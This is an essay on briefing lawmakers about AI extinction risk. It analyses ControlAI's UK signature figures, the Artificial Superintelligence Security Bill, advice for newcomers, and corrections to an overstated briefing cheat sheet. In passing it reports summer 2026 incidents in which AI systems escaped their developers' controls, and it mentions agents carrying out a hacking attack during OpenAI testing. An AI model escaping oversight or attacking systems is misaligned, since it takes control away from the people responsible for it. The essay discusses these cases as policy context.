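The best argument for opening with extinction is that the danger officials hear about affects the policy they choose. Andrea Miotti, who founded ControlAI, argues in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that merely slowing AI development would do nothing about the threat, and that governments must prohibit superintelligence worldwide. One would expect him to say this given his role, but Wasil makes a similar point without calling for a ban. He says American officials' standard response to a dangerous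 new technology is to develop it first and stay ahead of rivals. An official who hears that AI is powerful and dangerous, but not that its developers could lose control of it, may sensibly conclude that the United States should build it faster. Something like this happened after the Mythos demonstration in Congress.

García Martínez warns that a briefer who changes her message to suit each party will be found out, because politicians compare notes. It is also dishonest for a briefer who thinks extinction is the main danger to talk only about deepfakes, because she is hiding her main concern from someone who has to decide whether to trust her.

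An aide who is used to discounting warnings of a crisis can look up a past hacking incident, but human extinction has no precedent to check. Nearer harms also have more obvious remedies. One parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez's explanation to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" Wasil met staff who accepted that AI might cause extinction but did nothing, perhaps because no single office could do much about a problem of that size. Some measures, such as audits and incident reporting, would help against both nearer harms and extinction, so a legislator can vote for them without settling the argument about superintelligence.

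Much of this dispute confuses the warning with the policy request. Green-Lowe spoke openly about catastrophic risks, but talk of a ban ended his meetings. ControlAI warned of extinction but at first asked only for binding regulation, and asked for a ban once it had a group of supporters. In both cases, people tolerated an extreme warning when it came with a fairly moderate request. Wasil combined a milder warning with a moderate request and also got a polite hearing.

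These accounts can't show which warning works better, because the briefers worked in different countries and years, and García Martínez mostly met politicians while the other two mostly met staff. A statement about AI and cyberattacks might have attracted twice as many signatures as ControlAI's, or might have been too bland to get noticed. On this evidence, a briefer who is worried about extinction has little reason to hide that worry, or to expect it to persuade more people than a claim they can check.

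### What the sign-up figures mean

In May 2025, García Martínez reported that one in three of the lawmakers she had met supported ControlAI's campaign. A year later, lgonza and a co-author gave higher figures on the Effective Altruism Forum. By 5 May 2026, ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings in the UK and had 125 supporters. Of the politicians who did not already support the campaign when ControlAI briefed them, about 48.5% came to support it. The ratio of supporters to meetings is higher, at 78%, because it includes supporters who signed by email or before their meeting started.

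Even if that 48.5% applied to all 160 meetings, the briefings would account for only about 78 signatures. At least about 45 supporters, more than a third, must have signed for some other reason. lgonza attributes five to ten of them to emails from constituents. Colleagues' recommendations may explain many of the rest, which is plausible because Zelizer's experiments also found that legislators influence one another.

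The share of briefed lawmakers who signed rose from one in three to nearly one in two. A third of the first 70 lawmakers is about 23, so if the briefings produced 78 signatures in total, the other 90 meetings produced about 55, a rate of 61%. Some of the first 70 may have signed months after their briefing, in which case 61% overstates the success of the later meetings. Otherwise, ControlAI became almost twice as successful. García Martínez had more practice by then, and politicians take less of a risk when they join a long list of colleagues. But existing supporters had also started introducing people, probably those they thought likely to agree.

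Selection affects the earlier figure too, because lawmakers who answer an email about AI risk are probably more worried about it than those who delete it. If, to use invented numbers, ControlAI wrote to 1,000 politicians, 130 agreed to meet and 63 of those signed, the campaign would have gained the support of 48% of the people it met and 6% of the people it approached. Some supporters certainly knew the subject already. ControlAI's list of supporters includes Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI. According to Hansard, one peer in the Lords debate of 8 January 2026 urged the government to recognise publicly that superintelligence poses an extinction threat, and traced a lifelong interest in the subject to a book called *The Silicon Idol*, so that interest can't be attributed to a briefing.

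A signature is better evidence of a politician's beliefs than a compliment, since a politician who only wants to be polite can praise the meeting and decline to sign. But a signature doesn't always mean the politician is fully convinced. When ControlAI began its campaign, Ted Lieu was the only sitting legislator anywhere who had signed a statement on AI extinction risk, by lgonza's count. He still had doubts about existential risk in late 2023.

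ControlAI could measure the effect of its briefings fairly easily. Among lawmakers who have agreed to meet, it could brief a random half in the spring and the rest in the autumn, and count how many in each half sign its statement over the summer. Nobody appears to have done this, so it is unclear how many supporters would have signed if ControlAI had just emailed them the statement.

lgonza and the co-author tried a different comparison, with eight other British campaigns. They concluded that ControlAI was among the fastest and most efficient they had found, and that it deserved more funding. They belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that some of ControlAI's staff founded, and they got much of their data from ControlAI. They disclosed both facts and invited criticism.

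Their conclusion depends on which supporters are counted. Of the 125 supporters, 93 sit at Westminster, about 46 of them MPs and the rest peers. Zero Hour, a campaign for a climate and nature bill, signed up 192 MPs and 54 peers in about five and a half years. The People's Pledge, which called for a referendum on EU membership, signed up 87 MPs in a year.

| Campaign | All lawmakers per year | MPs per year |
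|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 94 | about 35 |
| Zero Hour | 45 | about 35 |
| People's Pledge | 87 | 87 |

ControlAI recruited lawmakers overall about twice as fast as Zero Hour. It recruited MPs at about the same rate as Zero Hour and less than half as fast as the People's Pledge. These rates assume that ControlAI's campaign took 16 months, starting in December 2024. García Martínez dates the first briefings to September 2024, which would make all of ControlAI's rates about a fifth lower.

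lgonza also puts ControlAI's reach at about 8.9% of all parliamentarians. This implies a total of about 1,400, which is roughly the membership of the two Westminster houses, but 32 of the 125 supporters sit in the devolved legislatures. Counting only Westminster members gives 6.6%.

The comparison is a hard one for ControlAI because the other campaigns were all well known and fairly successful. ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament at the start and only about three staff on this work. Its subject was also new to most politicians, whereas the People's Pledge could draw on Eurosceptic MPs and a friendly press. But Zero Hour's figure is an average over more than five years, and the easiest supporters usually sign first, so ControlAI's rate may fall as it runs out of sympathetic lawmakers.

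### From signatures to legislation

Some of ControlAI's signatories have also proposed legislation. In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel, who chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, tabled an amendment to a government cybersecurity bill that ControlAI had helped him draft. The amendment would have let ministers order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency, and according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, it might have been the first law to define superintelligence. Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports that the government later rejected the idea of a kill switch.

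ControlAI had also been writing its own bill with help from a parliamentary lawyer, Daniel Greenberg, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*. Sobel introduced it in the Commons on 8 September 2026 as the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. It would ban developing superintelligent AI, impose criminal penalties for breaking the ban and require the government to seek an international agreement, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

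The bill defines superintelligence by its effects. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quotes the definition, which covers any AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities. This avoids arguments about what counts as intelligence. But a developer might discover that a system meets the definition only after building it. This is presumably why the bill would also restrict "precursors", the resources that someone could use to develop such a system.

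On the day the bill was introduced, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government would not support the ban, though it was exploring narrower measures on national security. A week later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Andy Burnham to back the ban, and the government replied that it was not the right approach, according to Stan (2026) in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. That is fewer than the 93 Westminster members who had supported the original statement by May. Some of those 93 may want regulation but not a ban, or may not have seen the letter in time.

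Some of this activity may instead have been a response to the incidents of summer 2026. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, linked the British and American bills to growing fears that powerful systems would escape human control. The incidents can't explain the first 125 signatures or the kill-switch amendment, which came before July, but they may well have helped Sobel's bill get attention in September.

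In the United States, the incidents probably had more influence than the briefings. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence that same month, little more than a year after Green-Lowe had written that talk of a ban ended meetings. ControlAI had briefed 18 members of Congress and staff in more than 90 offices in about nine months, and had shared a draft bill with offices from both parties. But Sanders's office said the law was necessary because AI systems had recently escaped their developers' controls, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. Sanders and Casar are also only two members of Congress, and most of the offices Green-Lowe visited might still react the same way.

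In Britain, ControlAI has mostly briefed backbenchers, while companies have concentrated on ministers. lgonza counted at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with the industry and its allies between late 2024 and the end of 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI. These meetings don't prove influence, and ministers have good reasons to talk to companies. But ministers control most of the parliamentary timetable, and a backbencher's bill like Sobel's rarely passes without their help. Parliament scheduled the second reading of Sobel's bill, the first debate on its principles, for 13 November 2026, and Mondaq expected little progress after that.

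Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, the most successful campaign in lgonza's comparison, had far more support in the Commons than ControlAI, whose 46 or so MPs are about 7% of the House. The Big Ask began in 2005 and persuaded 412 MPs, or 64%, to sign a motion in favour of a climate change law. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, and more than 100 organisations joined the coalition. The Climate Change Act passed three and a half years after the launch.

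## Advice to newcomers on briefing policymakers

Most newcomers start with one email to one office, whereas the Big Ask had about 200,000 letter-writers behind it. Newcomers can choose from many guides. Suhay and colleagues checked the websites of more than 200 scientific societies and found at least some advice on talking to policymakers on about 40 of them. A letter in Issues in Science and Technology's *Helping Scientists and Engineers Work With Congress* still recommends a 1992 handbook by William G. Wells Jr., whose 17 "cardinal rules" include preparing well. Researchers have tested very little of this advice, so it may have lasted because it works or because each new guide borrows from the last.

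### Before the meeting

In his dialogue with hath, Wasil recommends first asking people who have dealt with policymakers what surprised them and what they got wrong (Orpheus and hath). He also role-played meetings with policymakers he knew, asked them for blunt feedback, and practised in low-stakes meetings. Suhay and colleagues suggest rehearsing with a friend outside the field, who will notice jargon that a colleague would miss. They advise memorising a five-minute version of the argument and a one-minute version, in case the aide has to leave early.

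The next step is to find out who will be listening. Suhay and colleagues suggest looking up the legislator's committees, past bills and district, as well as the aide's own background. In Britain, García Martínez searches Hansard by keyword to see what a parliamentarian has already said about AI. If the aide's knowledge is hard to judge, the safest plan is to assume she knows little but have the technical details ready.

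In Congress, committees deserve particular attention. One commenter on Wasil's account complained that he had never mentioned them, and argued that the least powerful members are the easiest to meet because their staff exist partly to make visitors feel heard. The claim is cynical and came without data, but it is a useful warning to anyone who measures progress by counting meetings. Wasil agreed that a bill needs a sympathetic chair and at least one committee member who will champion it. De Simone, who lobbies for PauseAI US, a group that wants to pause the development of advanced AI, concentrated on members of relevant committees in both parties. Which committee is relevant depends on what a newcomer wants Congress to do, so she should decide that before she emails anyone.

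Suhay and colleagues say that offices have more time when Congress is out of session, though many aides take their holidays then. They also advise sharing information while staff are still drafting a bill, because outsiders have much less influence after it leaves committee.

### Who should go

Advocates disagree about whether a newcomer should go to Washington at all. Green-Lowe, who ran a lobbying organisation and thought the field spent too little on lobbying, wrote that "we really need everyone we can get" there (quoted in García Martínez). The prominent figure who told Wasil not to go evidently disagreed, and so did many of the people Wasil met in Washington, whom he found too protective of existing efforts.

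The policymakers Suhay and colleagues interviewed said that credentials help, but the published accounts suggest that a newcomer can manage with an organisation's name instead. Wasil, who had little political experience, and García Martínez, an economist by training, both wrote to offices on behalf of a group. Zelizer was an unpaid intern, but he had the backing of a veterans caucus and the Speaker's office. These accounts don't show how an unknown person with no affiliation would fare. Such a person can still make contact as a constituent, and Suhay and colleagues suggest that constituents begin with their legislator's local office. Constituents can say that they are worried about AI and ask what the legislator thinks, without claiming to be experts.

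The same commenter, who is anonymous, made a much stronger claim about charisma, that success in policy takes about the top 1%, including a sense of humour close to a professional comedian's. García Martínez also values warmth, and advises learning people's names, smiling and accepting a coffee if the MP offers one. But she thinks charm is not enough, and usually goes with a colleague so that one can be friendly while the other is precise. Zelizer's experiment is the only relevant test, and it is indirect. Legislators became more likely to cosponsor the bills he explained than the other bills on his list. His personality alone can't explain that difference, so what he told them must have mattered to some extent, though a duller briefer might have achieved less with the same facts.

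The most serious objection to sending a newcomer is that a bad meeting could make offices refuse everyone who comes later. Wasil called this fear reasonable. It is plausible, since offices extend trust to organisations as well as individuals, and an aide who meets one alarmist may expect the next visitor to be another. None of the briefers describes an office turning someone away because of an earlier visitor, but offices rarely give their reasons. The damage Wasil does report was among his fellow advocates, some of whom spread rumours that he had acted without consulting anyone. He wished he had written down his reasoning, whom he had consulted and what could go wrong, and circulated it before he left.

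A newcomer probably shouldn't have her first meeting with the chair of a key committee. She can practice at much less risk by going along with someone experienced or by starting with her own representative. If the subject is virology and a virologist is willing to go, the virologist should do most of the talking.

### During the meeting

Briefers routinely underestimate how many of their words need explaining. Suhay and colleagues point out that even "correlation" can be jargon to an aide, and García Martínez adds "frontier systems" and "jailbreaking". She looks for phrases that a politician can repeat, such as "AI is grown, not built", meaning that a model learns its abilities from data instead of being programmed with them line by line. The phrase is memorable and mostly fair, but it could suggest that developers have no control over the result, when in fact they choose the data and what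 to reward during training.

García Martínez attributes her main claims to people with more authority than she has. On loss of control, she quotes Peter Kyle, then the British technology secretary, who said in 2025 that losing oversight of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". An aide can look up the quote, and nobody can call Kyle a fringe campaigner. However, he was describing how bad the outcome would be and did not say how likely it was. A briefer who attributes a claim has to report what the person claimed, including any conditions.

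She also prefers competence to confidence, because many people in Parliament sound sure of themselves but are wrong. A newcomer can show competence by saying how certain each claim is and admitting when a question is outside their field. Suhay and colleagues would also have the newcomer disclose where experts disagree and any conflict of interest. One simple method is to say whether each harm has already happened, whether somebody has measured the capability in a test, or whether it is a forecast. No one has tested whether such candour persuades legislative staff, and in a single meeting a confident lobbyist could easily be more persuasive. The better reason to be candid is that the listener may act on what she hears.

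A briefer can vary her examples for different offices as long as she keeps the claim the same. She could talk about a hospital in one district and a port in another, but give both offices the same estimate of the danger. This approach follows two pieces of advice that seem to conflict. Suhay and colleagues recommend drawing attention to local effects and shared values, while García Martínez warns against changing the message for different parties. Suhay and colleagues also insist that a story should reflect what typically happens. This is difficult for AI, because the most gripping stories are usually about unusual events. Anyone who describes the Hugging Face attack, for example, should add that OpenAI was testing the agents' ability to hack.

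Advice differs on whether to ask for a specific policy. FABBS's *Public Interest*, a page of advice from a federation of behavioural and brain science societies, tells researchers to keep meetings "policy-neutral". Wasil learned nearly the opposite lesson, and would bring draft legislation if he did it again. Suhay and colleagues offer a compromise. They think a scientist shouldn't recommend a policy *as an expert* unless she is an expert on policy, but is free to recommend it as a citizen if she makes the switch clear. They also list 16 things an official can do. Several are fairly neutral, such as putting a question to a witness or requesting a briefing from an agency, both of which a single office can do within weeks.

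A briefer with a more ambitious proposal should decide beforehand which parts of it she would give up. García Martínez compares a policy to a building, where some parts hold up the roof and others are decoration.

### After the meeting

Wasil began carrying a printed one-page summary halfway through his trip and wished he had done so from the start. He also regretted that his group's submission to NTIA was more than 20 pages long. Since staff look for citations and funders, the summary should list its sources and where to find the full report.

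If the briefer couldn't answer a question, that is a good reason to write the next day. Wasil also contacted everyone when his NTIA submission was ready, and sent personal messages to the most interested staff. García Martínez follows up "relentlessly" and says nobody has been angry with her, but people who found her emails annoying may not have replied. Suhay and colleagues recommend judging whether further messages are welcome, which is easier if each one contains something new, such as a study, an answer or a correction.

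The evidence behind all this is uneven.

| Advice | Kind of evidence | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Consult experienced people and rehearse | Mostly opinion | Wasil's one trip and a guide that draws on interviews |
| Approach the relevant committee | Experience | Campaigners' accounts, and the power of committees over bills |
| Use plain terms | Survey | Most congressional staff told Akerlof and colleagues that science is hard to explain to outsiders |
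| Attribute claims to respected people | Repeated experience and interviews | García Martínez's briefings, and staff who say they judge research by its source |
| State confidence and admit limits | Opinion | An ethical argument, with no test of whether it persuades |
| Connect the issue to the district | Surveys and interviews | Staff say constituents influence legislators |
| Tell a documented story | Experiment | More clicks on emails, which may not mean more belief |
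| Explain a specific bill and leave a short summary | Experiment | Zelizer's briefings increased cosponsorship, but he didn't test the handout separately |
| Make one feasible ask | Repeated experience | Moderate requests went better than a ban in Green-Lowe's meetings |
| Keep following up | Repeated experience | García Martínez's account, with no comparison group |

### Checking a cheat sheet

Many newcomers will rely on figures that others have collected. *Congressional Briefing Printouts* (Torres, 2026) offers materials for meetings with congressional offices, made with resources from ControlAI and PauseAI. Its *Meeting Cheat Sheet* is a page of statistics, phrases and replies for the briefer's own use. Most of the general advice is sensible, such as saying "I don't know" when that is true. The 30-minute plan is riskier because it leaves questions and the briefer's request until minute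 22, and an aide may have to leave by then.

A briefer can accurately say that 97% of Americans agree AI needs rules, citing the Gallup poll described in Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*. But only 54% thought the government should write the rules for companies, while 53% thought companies should agree on shared rules among themselves (respondents could evidently choose both). A legislator deciding whether to regulate would learn more from the poll's finding that 80% wanted the government to maintain rules on safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Gallup ran a new survey in June 2026, so a briefer should check whether these figures have changed.

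Torres next attributes a "10-25% chance of civilizational catastrophe" to the head of Anthropic. Newcomer's *AI Kills Us All (with Daniel H. Wilson)* (2023) quotes Amodei giving that range for the chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". The paraphrase is fair, but the sheet omits the date, and the estimate was two and a half years old when Torres last updated the page. Amodei has also given other figures. He told Fortune (2023) that the risk was "maybe 10% or 20%" and that his guess was that things would go really well. In Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), he gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". None of these estimates comes with a time limit or a calculation, and a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation need not mean extinction. An accurate version would be: "In 2025 Dario Amodei put the chance of AI going really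 badly at 25%, which is his personal judgement."

Torres then relies too heavily on such guesses. The suggested reply to "experts disagree" is that they disagree about the size and timing of the risk, but not its existence, and that "even the floor is 10%". That floor is wrong. In the AI Impacts survey that Lord Strasburger apparently misremembered in the House of Lords, about half of the researchers gave a figure below 10%. This also undermines the sheet's comparison with an aeroplane that has a 10% chance of crashing. Airlines can estimate the risk of a crash from past crashes, but there is no comparable record for estimating the risk that advanced AI destroys a civilisation.

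The sheet claims "64% support" for its main request, a ban on superintelligence through national security agencies. This probably refers to a poll by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, in which just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe. A conditional pause is different from a ban, and support for a pause doesn't show which agencies should enforce it. Nearly three-quarters favoured slow, heavily regulated development, which would be a better figure for a briefer asking for regulation.

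The sheet also credits its tips to "140+ congressional briefings". García Martínez gave those briefings in the United Kingdom, and an aide in Washington could find this out with one search. The claim that one in three lawmakers took a public stance comes from her first 70 or so meetings.

Torres also responds to the suspicion that AI executives exaggerate the risk to attract investment. He says extinction risk "isn't a sales pitch", but plenty of people think it is. In a September 2026 post, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that people widely treated the post as either a blunder or fear marketing before the company's stock market listing. Pointing to scientists who own no shares in AI companies is more convincing.

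Some lines are fine. Scientists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, so it did take under seven years to get from the laboratory to Hiroshima. Several other lines need a source or narrower wording.

| Claim on the sheet | Likely objection | Safer version |
|---|---|---|
| More than 695 AI scientists and notable figures signed the 2023 extinction statement | The count has no date, and "notable figures" may know little about AI | "Hundreds of people signed, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio" |
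| More than 136,000 people signed a statement on superintelligence | Most of them can't be AI experts | Call it a petition, or use a poll |
| 91 countries acknowledged in New Delhi that AI risks require international action | Which sentence did they agree to? | Quote the declaration itself or leave it out |
| There are zero federal safety requirements for AI development | Regulators already review some AI products, such as medical devices | "Congress hasn't required developers to test their most advanced models for catastrophic risks" |
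| The creators of AI understand about 3% of it | This was a guess by Amodei on a podcast, and he said "maybe" | "Developers can't fully explain how their models work" |
| OpenAI's board tried to slow down and was overruled in days | The board said it dismissed Sam Altman for a lack of candour | "OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in 2023, and he was back within days" |

### Rewriting an overstated claim

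The same kind of check works on a single sentence. Suppose a newcomer plans to say this to a senator's aide:

> "Experts agree that AI already lets anyone build a pandemic virus at home, and an attack is inevitable unless Congress acts now."

A sceptical aide could object to almost every phrase.

| Phrase | The aide's challenge |
|---|---|
| "Experts agree" | Which ones? Several biosecurity researchers have publicly disagreed. |
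| "already lets" | Has anybody done it? |
| "anyone" | Most novices in the 2026 laboratory trial failed, with or without AI. |
| "build a pandemic virus at home" | Where would they get the materials and equipment? |
| "inevitable" | By when, and who worked that out? |
| "acts now" | What do you want my boss to do? |

The newcomer could say this instead:

> "AI models can help beginners answer difficult biology questions, but experts disagree about how much that would help someone make a weapon. In a trial that Hong and colleagues published in 2026, beginners with AI didn't complete a set of virus-related laboratory tasks more often than beginners without it. The trial was too small to rule out a real benefit, and it used models from 2025. The law doesn't require companies to check who is buying custom DNA. Would the senator cosponsor a bill to require those checks?"

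If the newcomer isn't a biologist, she should say that she is summarising other people's work. She should also know the status of Cotton and Klobuchar's screening bill, which lapses when the current Congress ends in January 2027. After that, she would have to ask about a new version.

Staff who hear the rewritten claim are likely to ask why Congress should act if the trial found no clear effect. The newcomer can answer that the case for screening doesn't depend on AI, but she should also expect them to ask what the checks would cost small DNA companies.

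It is also too long for the aide to repeat to the senator in a corridor. A shorter version is "We don't know how much AI would help an attacker, but DNA companies don't have to check their customers, and this bill would make them."
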